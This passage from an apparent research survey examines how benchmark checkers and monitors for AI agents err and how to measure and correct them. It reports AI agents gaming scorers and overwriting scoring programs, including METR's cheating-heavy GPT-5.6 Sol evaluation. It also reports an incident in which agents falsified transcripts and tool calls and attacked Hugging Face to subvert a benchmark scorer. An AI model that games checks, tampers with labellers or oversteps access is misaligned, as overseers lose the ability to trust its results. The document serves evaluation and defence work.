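OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for two further reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task, and this review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

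The agreement between the two reviews gives some reassurance, but both covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither could find faults in the other 445. The engineers could also read the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion, so the two reviews may not have been fully independent. The reviews differed most on loose tests, which the engineers named as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Loose tests may be harder to notice because a wrongly accepted solution leaves no error message.

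Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10% of all tasks are both broken and passed. A model might pass such a task because the test is weak, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it remembered the original solution, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Checkers that compare stored state

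Comparing stored state can also give wrong results, because the evaluator has to choose which records to compare and what they should contain. It seems safer than running tests on code, though, because a record is either in the database or not.

Zhu and colleagues developed a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had faults in how they judged success. The checklist has three requirements for state comparison:

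- The reference must include every final state that a successful agent could reach. Otherwise, the checker is too strict.
- The comparison must include state that the task should leave alone. Otherwise, the checker is blind to damage there.
- The required state must be complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to produce it. Otherwise, the checker is too loose.

τ-bench fails the third requirement. In some of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that stops immediately leaves it unchanged too. Such a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. An agent that prints out all the data does slightly better, with 40% and 9.6%,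 because some tasks also search the reply for a short string such as "4".

Zhu and colleagues say this overestimates performance by 38%. That claim is too strong, because a competent agent that checks the ticket and refuses gets the same credit and deserves it. The scores of these two simple agents are better understood as baselines. An airline score of 40%, for example, is no higher than an agent can get without reading the customer's message.

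The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, still has 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, according to *Veritas* (2026). An agent that does nothing passes the database comparison on these tasks, but it may still fail them because the benchmark can also check for expected tool calls and required text.

A true label can also mislead if the checker tests the wrong proposition. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites, in one case by making a database pause and measuring the delay. The checker looked for the command "SLEEP" in the database log, but the command could appear there without running, so an agent could pass without causing any delay. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

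In OSWorld, some checkers became wrong after release. Of 46 Chrome tasks, 13 no longer worked because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of the best open-source agent by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate is correct only if the agent would have completed all 13 tasks, so it is probably an upper limit.

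### How often is a recorded failure wrong?

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged each run from its actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' judgements. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 on which they had agreed.

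| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
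| AssistantBench | Answer text, against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker rejected the answer. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

WorkArena's result gives some support for checking records instead of text. But with only 24 runs, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. WorkArena could also pass runs that should fail, which the audit couldn't detect because Dong and colleagues reviewed only runs marked as failures.

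The reviewers' labels are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that all of them reviewed, the share of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group. Without screenshots, one model found 8 cases of correct work being rejected, down from 14 with them, and the other found 6, down from 10.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025), for which experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents, also found that rule-based checkers tend to underreport success. The two findings aren't fully independent, since Dong and colleagues took 93 of their 150 runs from that collection.

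Over-strict checkers also affect research that uses their verdicts as labels. For instance, Advani's count of agents that falsely claimed success could have included correct runs that the database comparison had rejected.

### What happens to scores after correction?

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four settings. The agent kept a written memory of its progress in all four, and in two it also received a guide to the usual procedure. The researchers reviewed every failure and changed the verdict to success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements.

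| Setting | Step limit | Successes according to the checker | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 | 58 |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 | 61 |
| Memory | 25 | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 | 63 |

The review raised each score by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The top setting stayed the same, but a developer would draw a different conclusion about the step limit. In the checker's results, the memory-only agent completed six fewer tasks when it had ten extra steps. After the review, the difference was only one task.

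These corrections could only raise scores, because Gan and colleagues didn't review the runs that the checker had accepted. WebArena also accepts some failed runs, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. In one case, a language-model judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes plus 8 when the correct travel time was 63 minutes. The two kinds of error may partly cancel out in the average score, but the individual verdicts are still wrong.

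*WebArena Verified* tries to fix both kinds of error. Its developers audited all 812 WebArena tasks and replaced text search with comparisons suited to each type of answer. For tasks that change stored state, the benchmark now checks that state. Agents must also return a status code. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent that can't complete a task must report a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of the catch-all "N/A" that was previously accepted.

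Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. Version 2.0 went through human review, review with language models and attempts to exploit its tests before release, but *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. The instructions and the checker disagreed in 57% of the faulty tasks. Something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed in 43%, and 29% had problems with the computing environment. Some tasks had more than one kind of fault.

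Across 19 agents run on both the original and the repaired version, scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and positions by up to three places. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Someone using the original scores would therefore have chosen correctly between a strong agent and a weak one, but might have chosen wrongly between two neighbours on the leaderboard.

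Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than 50% after repairs mainly to their checkers. Other repairs removed credit for incorrect solutions, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Some repairs also raised time or memory limits, so the score changes don't measure checker errors alone.

Even small changes in scores can reorder a crowded leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. Average scores fell by only about two percentage points, but 24% of the top 50 positions turned out to be wrong. (Their appendix gives 40.9% for this benchmark, apparently because it swaps the figure with the one for a smaller version.)

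Checkers can still be wrong after a round of repairs. *Veritas* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks, and the tests gave no verdict on another 10. The study's computing environment may partly explain these results. A checker can also be wrong when the reference solution passes, because both can contain the same mistake. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors of this kind in benchmarks based on written policies.

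### A monitor can't report what no proposition names

Reviewers can find over-strict and loose checkers by comparing them with the task statement. This doesn't work for blind checkers, because the harm is missing from both the checker and the task statement, so the evaluator has to think of it independently.

Step-by-step labels have the same problem, since even a perfect labeller outputs only the propositions that someone has defined. If the agent in the compliant refund run reads out another customer's address at step 6, the label is still {*verified*}, and no formula over *verified* and *refund* can detect the disclosure.

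A final-state checker misses even more, because it can't distinguish between runs that end in the same state. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) examined 206 tasks from STATE-Bench that require an agent to change stored records. In nine of them, the changes cancel out and the final state is the same as the initial one, so comparing final states can't distinguish an agent that did all the work from one that did none.

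One remedy is a catch-all proposition, such as "something changed that the task did not call for". τ-bench does something similar by comparing the whole database with the reference, so an unnecessary extra refund would make the agent fail. But the broader the comparison, the more likely it is to reject harmless differences. One Terminal-Bench task asked agents to speed up a database query, and its checker required the database file to stay identical byte for byte. This protects the data, so Buchanan and colleagues kept the test and added the requirement to the instructions, which hadn't mentioned it. A catch-all also covers only what the environment stores, so a database comparison would miss an agent reading out an address in a chat.

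Another remedy is to generate propositions automatically. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use one language model to choose an agent's actions and another to review completed runs and write LTL rules for later attempts. For simulated household tasks, they first define by hand the few propositions that describe the goal. Fixed templates supply the rest:

- For each object, a proposition can state whether it is open, cooked, frozen, dusty, stained or soaked, and which room it is in.
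- For each pair of objects, a proposition can state whether one is inside, on top of, under or next to the other.
- Further propositions describe what the robot is holding and which action it takes on which object.

The number of possible propositions grows quickly with the number of objects. With 20 objects, the four relations between pairs alone give 20 × 19 × 4 = 1,520, so the program adds a proposition only when it detects the corresponding state or action during a run.

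The templates help an evaluator because they cover objects that the task never mentions. If the agent soaks a book while cleaning the kitchen, the label can include "the book is soaked" even though nobody anticipated it. However, somebody still has to write a rule against soaking books, and the templates can't produce a proposition for a kind of harm that the simulator doesn't represent.

An agent completed 72 of 100 household tasks with LogicGuard and 47 without it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the generated propositions, because it changed the rules at the same time. Some of the gain may also come from extra attempts, since the reviewing model worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds.

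LogicGuard's remaining failures most often occurred because the propositions weren't expressive enough. One task, for example, was to place four plates in four boxes so that each box contained a plate. The templates produce a separate proposition for each pairing of a plate with a box, such as "plate 1 is inside box 3", so a rule has to cover all 24 correct arrangements. A proposition such as "every box contains a plate" would make the rule simple, but no template generates it. Gokhale and colleagues wrote the propositions by hand for a second set of experiments, in the game Minecraft.

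## What changes when the agent can exploit the oracle?

In the previous section, agents mostly ran into the checkers' faults by accident. If an agent looks for such faults, or its training rewards it for hitting them, the checker's accuracy on ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to how reliable its verdicts will be.

Suppose a checker is 99% accurate on a random sample of runs, and its only errors are passing runs that should fail. If an agent can complete a task properly half the time and retries until it passes, about 2% of its passes are false (0.01/0.51). With the same checker, an agent that can't do the task at all still has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and every such pass is false.

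This agent only retries at random. Training has a stronger effect, because it makes whatever passed more likely next time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a perfect checker and used it to train two small language models on arithmetic. In one version, the checker also accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the planted word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

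The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another version, the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. They also found that one error pattern made training collapse, while a symmetric version with a strictly higher error rate only held training back.

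Random errors do less damage because an agent can't learn to trigger them. If a checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, a correct answer still passes more often than a wrong one. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors, but a different model collapsed at 30%.

Accidental errors can be as harmful as planted ones. One language-model judge tended to approve phrases that open a line of reasoning, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of that model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". But in another study, weak unit tests inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate the danger, but acknowledge that nobody has measured this directly during training.

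*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to an agent's usual behaviour. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the true goal, and it correlates with that goal while the agent behaves as usual. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces worse results on the true goal than the usual behaviour did. In the paper's traffic simulator, higher average speed went with shorter journeys as long as the cars drove much as people do. When an agent optimised speed, the correlation broke down and journeys took longer. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on human feedback.

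They reduced the damage by penalising agents for straying from the usual behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent against the worst proxy that fits a given correlation. Accuracy still matters, since Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees good results. However, a low error on the original data may not be enough, mainly because optimisation changes which situations the agent encounters. An evaluator should therefore report which agent's behaviour was used to measure the oracle's accuracy, and whether that agent had any reason to look for the oracle's errors.

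### Gaps, altered inputs and altered labellers

An agent can get a false label in three ways, which need different remedies:

| What the agent does | Refund example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a gap in the check | The labeller reports *verified* after any successful identity check, and the agent checks a different customer | Define the proposition more precisely |
| Alters what the labeller reads | The labeller reads a field in the customer's record, and the agent fills it in without a check | Read the fact from a source the agent can't change |
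| Alters the labeller | The agent changes the labeller's settings so that it always reports *verified* | Keep the labeller out of the agent's reach |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinctions for rewards. In one hypothetical example of an altered input, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

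Whether an agent is behaving normally or tampering with an input depends on what the designer intended. Turning a camera and sticking a picture over its lens both change the labeller's input. Everitt and colleagues count such a change as tampering only if the agent changes the relationship between the facts and the observation beyond the intended range. A customer-service agent may have good reasons to edit a customer's record, so the evaluator has to specify which fields it may change.

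They also point out that an agent has some reason to keep the observations it relies on accurate. This protection disappears if the labeller has a separate source, as a state oracle often does. Separation makes the source harder to reach, but an agent that does reach it loses nothing by corrupting it.

Agents that can exploit the oracle don't always do so. Gupta and Joshi cite two experiments in which models could overwrite the program that scored them. In one, a model eventually overwrote it in 99.9% of runs, while its real success rate fell to 1.2%. In the other, only two of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat.

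### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extend the Markov decision process to cover all of these failures. Each state s has a true reward R(s), but the agent sees only an observed reward

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

where C is a corruption function. If C returns the true reward in every state, nothing is corrupt. In a real boat-racing game, an agent found that it could score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In the model, C raises the observed reward in the states on that loop.

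They prove that no agent can reliably learn the true reward if any corruption function is possible. Suppose a household robot observes a reward of 1 when it stands in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. It would observe the same rewards in a world without corruption, where standing in the shower really is worth 1, and in a world where corruption reverses both rewards and only baking has any value. If the robot spends a share x of its time in the shower and bakes for the rest, its average true reward is x in the first world and 1 − x in the second. In at least one of them, it gets at most half of what an agent that knew the true reward would get. The general proof likewise pairs every possible world with a mirror image that produces identical observations.

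An evaluator who has only the oracle's labels also cannot tell whether a long series of "no violation" labels came from a compliant agent and an accurate oracle, or from an agent that has learned what the oracle misses.

An agent can do very badly even when few rewards are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues consider a world with n states in which at most two rewards are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. In the worst case, even an agent that knows some rewards may be corrupt falls short of the best possible result by an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where the maximum reward is 1. With 200 states, the observed reward is correct in at least 99% of them, yet the shortfall is 0.995. The agent settles in the state that looks best, which may be one of the two corrupt ones.

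The problem becomes solvable with independent evidence about the same state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing can contradict a corrupt reward there. In what the 2017 paper calls decoupled reinforcement learning, it can also observe that reward from other states. If at most q states give corrupt observations, the agent can learn the true reward of every state that satisfies one of two conditions:

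- At least one of the states from which the agent can observe the reward is known to be safe.
- The agent can observe the reward from more than 2q states, so that correct observations always outnumber corrupt ones.

For an evaluator, the equivalent would be three separate records of whether an identity check took place. If the agent can have corrupted at most one, the evaluator can accept the answer that at least two share. This fails if all three records copy the same database, because one change there would corrupt them all. Adding language-model judges may not provide enough independence either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges made such similar errors that the judges were worth only about two independent votes.

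### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

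GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, at least as far as METR could detect. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR labelled these runs:

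| Label for cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model's actions are the same in every row and only the label changes, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The choice of label also affects how the model ranks against its competitors. At 11.3 hours, it would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer.

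METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have managed some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success in all three rows.

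METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals. It sensibly relied on other evidence, namely the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, but OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied those scores, and they depend on checkers of their own.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified vulnerability. As proof, the agent submits a "flag", a piece of data from inside the system. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, and any passing score on those tasks must be a mistake.

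METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main motive seemed to be to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

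The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each flag. So they looked for ways to replace the target software, falsify their transcripts or interfere with the scoring. In the terms used above, they were trying to alter both the labeller's input and the labeller itself.

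OpenAI hadn't implemented the transcript check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks. The incident shows that a check can influence agents' behaviour even if it is never implemented, and that agents may focus on the check instead of the task. This isn't enough to conclude that stricter checks cause attacks, because without the check these agents would have passed impossible tasks unnoticed.

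The evidence about motives is good but imperfect. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Roughly 7% contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

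### Can labels come from a source the agent can't write to?

Some agents in the incident realised that they could edit logs on their own machines, but concluded that a scorer would probably use a different copy. METR thinks they were right. Evaluators should take labels from a source that the agent can't write to.

The protection has to cover the whole path from the fact to the label, so storing the record elsewhere isn't enough. The agents behind the falsified tool calls had tampered with the system that executed the calls, so the real transcripts contained false commands or outputs even though nobody had edited them afterwards. In the refund example, the identity service should send its result straight to the labeller, not through any system that the agent controls.

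The evaluator cannot completely separate the agent from the records the oracle reads, because the agent's actions must change some of them. When the agent pays a refund, for example, the payment record must change and *refund* must become true. The evaluator can only try to ensure that such records change when the corresponding event happens, and not otherwise. Even then, the agent can exploit gaps in the definition of a proposition.

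Labels based on the whole history offer some further protection, because tampering is itself an action and so appears in the history. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, a reward based on the full history can in principle avoid the problem of altered inputs. Their construction rewards only that way of acting, which they admit isn't practical. But the incident suggests a more modest use of the idea, because the agents had to take steps visible in their transcripts before they could falsify tool calls. A labeller that recognised such a step could report every later proposition that depended on tool outputs as unknown.

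An evaluator can check separation by listing who has permission to change each source, but the list may miss unintended routes. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Comparing records from different systems is a stronger test, and can reveal missing or altered entries unless the agent has changed both records consistently. METR picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

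METR found no sign of more ambitious tampering. It argues that agents capable of erasing all traces of tampering would probably have left some less successful attempts behind. This argument is reasonable but becomes less reassuring as agents improve. In its June evaluation, METR warned that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection. It said ordinary testing before release can't determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

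## How should an evaluator test an oracle, and when should it be overruled?

An oracle that no agent can tamper with may still be wrong, so an evaluator should measure its errors before treating its labels as ground truth. Software testers do this with their oracles. *GAssert* (2021), which presents a tool for improving the checks inside a program, describes two kinds of "oracle deficiencies": false positives, where the oracle rejects a correct execution, and false negatives, where it accepts a faulty one. In agent evaluation, these are false alarms and missed violations.

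An oracle that never reports a violation also never gives a false alarm. *Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs* (2026), a paper about programs whose outputs vary at random, points out that "no false positives" could therefore describe either a well-calibrated oracle or an insensitive one. It recommends stating the false-positive rate an oracle is designed for, showing that the oracle achieves it, and also reporting recall and precision.

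The tool in *GAssert* gives priority to checks without false positives, because every false alarm starts a time-consuming round of debugging. Among those checks, it favors the ones with the fewest false negatives, and it reduced false negatives by 40% on average. An evaluator looking for rare but serious violations may want the opposite priority, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but nobody reviews a violation that the oracle missed.

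### Runs with known answers

An evaluator can measure missed violations by planting some. Software testers do this in mutation testing, where they deliberately put small faults into a program and count how many the tests detect. For the refund rule, the evaluator could take a compliant run, remove the identity check, rerun the rest and see whether the monitor reports the payment. If the labeller reads the shop's database, deleting the check from the log isn't enough, because the database would still contain the successful check.

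The labeller isn't always to blame for a planted violation that goes undetected. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites earlier work that sorts undetected program faults into three groups, which translate into three questions about an agent's run:

- Did the change break the rule at all? If an earlier login had already verified the customer, the run is still compliant without the check, and the evaluator should leave it out of the count.
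- Did the effect reach the labeller? It may be reading an old copy of the customer's record.
- Did the labeller have the evidence and still give the wrong label?

An oracle can't detect a fault that changes the expected answer in the same way as the actual one. Suppose a checker works out the correct refund by calling the shop's own refund function. If a planted fault makes that function add 10 dollars, the expected and actual amounts both rise by 10 dollars and the checker passes the run. To catch this fault, the checker has to get the expected amount from another source, such as a figure a person worked out beforehand.

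An evaluator shouldn't test a labeller on the same violations used to improve it. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* describes a project that, for this reason, used different mutation tools for improvement and testing. The number of test cases also matters. If a monitor catches all 30 planted violations, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of violations of that kind.

To measure false alarms, the evaluator runs several solutions known to be correct, so any violation the monitor reports is a mistake. The solutions should differ from one another, since an over-strict oracle may accept only the one its designer had in mind. In the refund example, one solution could check identity by email at the start, and another by name and zip code just before paying. Sixty varied compliant runs without a false alarm would support a false-alarm rate below 5%.

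The easiest test is to run an agent that does nothing. The run should produce no *refund* or *verified* labels, so any that appear are false reports, perhaps left over from an earlier run. The agent should also fail every task that requires an action. Its overall score gives a baseline for the other agents, as with τ-bench.

Besides a known-good solution, an evaluator can use a task that no honest agent can pass to test an oracle. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) calls these tasks "canary cases" and describes their use in a system where one language model rewrites prompts and another scores the results. Agents in that system had achieved perfect scores by reading cached answer keys, and the measured pass rate was 100% when the true rate was 68%. For the refund agent, a canary could be a request to refund an order that doesn't exist. If the oracle labels the refund successful,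 either the label is wrong or the agent has tampered with something.

### Second labellers and hand checks

Before comparing individual labels, an evaluator should look at the totals. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a judge whose 200 verdicts on a small model's trivia answers were tallied as 190 correct, none incorrect and 10 retracted. The researchers had already read transcripts with wrong answers, so the count of zero incorrect could not be right. The program that read the verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so it counted incorrect verdicts as correct.

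Wahi describes a similar failure. An optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings. The software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. These 3s happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. A count of identical ratings would have exposed the problem.

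A second labeller can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If two labellers disagree about a yes-or-no proposition, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 6% of steps, their error rates must average at least 3%. When they agree, both may have made the same mistake, so the second labeller should use a different source, such as the payment provider's records if the first reads the conversation.

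Two labellers can also disagree because they check for different things. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges looked for any factual error in answers that models had written from source passages, while the labels recorded only whether an answer repeated one planted error. People reviewed 25 cases where a judge had apparently raised a false alarm. In 22, the judge had found a different, genuine error. Two were mistakes in the labels, one was unclear, and none was confirmed as a false alarm. Scoring a judge against these labels would have counted correct findings as errors.

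The evaluator also needs to have people check a random sample by hand, including steps and traces that the oracle didn't flag. Many of the benchmark audits described earlier left these out. The reviewers should work without seeing the oracle's labels, or they may just agree with them.

Checking both groups also shows which labels are more reliable. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) studied methods that judge answers by comparing them with lists of accepted ones. Of 624 answers, one such method wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists were incomplete. An evaluator could therefore trust a match, but would need independent facts when there was no match. If an oracle fails in the same way, reviewers should spend more time on the propositions it leaves out than on those it reports.

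### Correcting a measured violation rate

Once an evaluator knows how often a monitor errs, they can correct the violation rate it reports. Let θ be the true share of traces with a violation and p the share that the monitor flags. Se and Sp are the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, as before. The flagged traces are the detected violations plus the false alarms:

p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)·(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

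θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and 12% of traces flagged, the estimated violation rate is 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%. In 1,000 traces, there would be about 82 violations, of which the monitor catches 74. It also flags 46 of the 918 clean traces, for a total of 120 flagged traces.

Both error rates must describe verdicts on whole traces, not single labels, and each rule needs its own correction.

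#### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of hand-checked traces. These form the calibration set. If it contains m₁ violating and m₀ clean traces, and the monitor then scores n others, a standard approximation for the variance of the estimate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

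where J = Se + Sp − 1. In the example, let n be 1,000, m₀ 200 and m₁ 100. The 95% interval then runs from about 4.2% to 12.3%. If the error rates were known exactly, it would run from 5.9% to 10.6%. The uncorrected figure of 12% has the narrowest interval, from 10% to 14%, but it doesn't even include the estimate of 8.2%.

Almost two thirds of the variance in this example comes from the 200 clean traces. Violations are rare, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many more traces than a small error in sensitivity. The best calibration set for these numbers would contain about eight clean traces for every violating one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying the Rogan–Gladen correction, reporting a confidence interval with the result, and choosing the mix of clean and violating traces adaptively to shorten that interval. *Efficient Inference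 for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample distribution, assuming the calibration traces are independent of the traces being scored.

The correction works badly with a weak judge because the variance is divided by J². In the example, J is 0.85, which increases the variance by a factor of 1.4. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, J would be 0.20 and the factor would be 25. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the monitor had flagged only 4% of traces, the estimate would be −1.2%. This may be chance, or the false-alarm rate may be lower on these traces than on the calibration set.

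Comparing two agents is harder because the monitor's error rates may differ between them, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines. Suppose agents A and B both break a rule in 8.2% of traces, but B's clean traces look more suspicious, so the monitor's specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B. The monitor flags 12% of A's traces and 16.6% of B's. An evaluator who calibrated the monitor on A and used the same error rates for both would estimate 8.2% for A and 13.6% for B. The correction would increase the false difference from 4.6 to 5.4 percentage points. Each agent needs its own calibration traces, or at least a check that the error rates are similar. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a different method, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimation itself and can let them vary between parts of the data.

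Sensitivity is particularly hard to estimate from a random sample. In the example, only 8 of the 880 unflagged traces contain a violation, so a reviewer who checks 100 of them would expect to find about one. If the reviewer found none, up to 3% of the unflagged traces (26 in total) could still contain violations, and the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 74%. Planted violations give a more precise figure, provided they resemble natural ones.

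Reviewers can skip the formula if they can check the traces that the monitor has just scored. They estimate the share of violations separately among flagged and unflagged traces, then average the two, weighted by the size of each group. In the example, this gives 0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.009, again about 8.2%. This estimate doesn't rely on error rates from an older or artificial set of traces, but it is still uncertain because unflagged traces contain few violations.

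### Who is right when the oracle and the judge disagree?

In the oracle prompt used by Alamdari and colleagues, the judge must never override the labels. Whether this is a good rule depends on how often each of them is wrong. Let a be the oracle's error rate and b the judge's, and assume that their errors are independent and that each proposition is equally likely to be true or false. When they disagree, either the oracle is right and the judge wrong, or the reverse, so the probability that the oracle is right is

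(1 − a)·b / [(1 − a)·b + a·(1 − b)]

With error rates of 1% for the oracle and 10% for the judge, the oracle is right in 0.099/0.108, or 92%, of their disagreements. If the oracle's error rate is 20% instead, that share falls to 31%. The table also shows how many of 1,000 labels would be wrong if the evaluator always deferred to the oracle, and how many would remain wrong if a reviewer settled every disagreement correctly.

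| Oracle's error rate | Judge's error rate | Disagreements | Oracle right when they disagree | Wrong under strict deference | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 108 | 92% | 10 | 1 |
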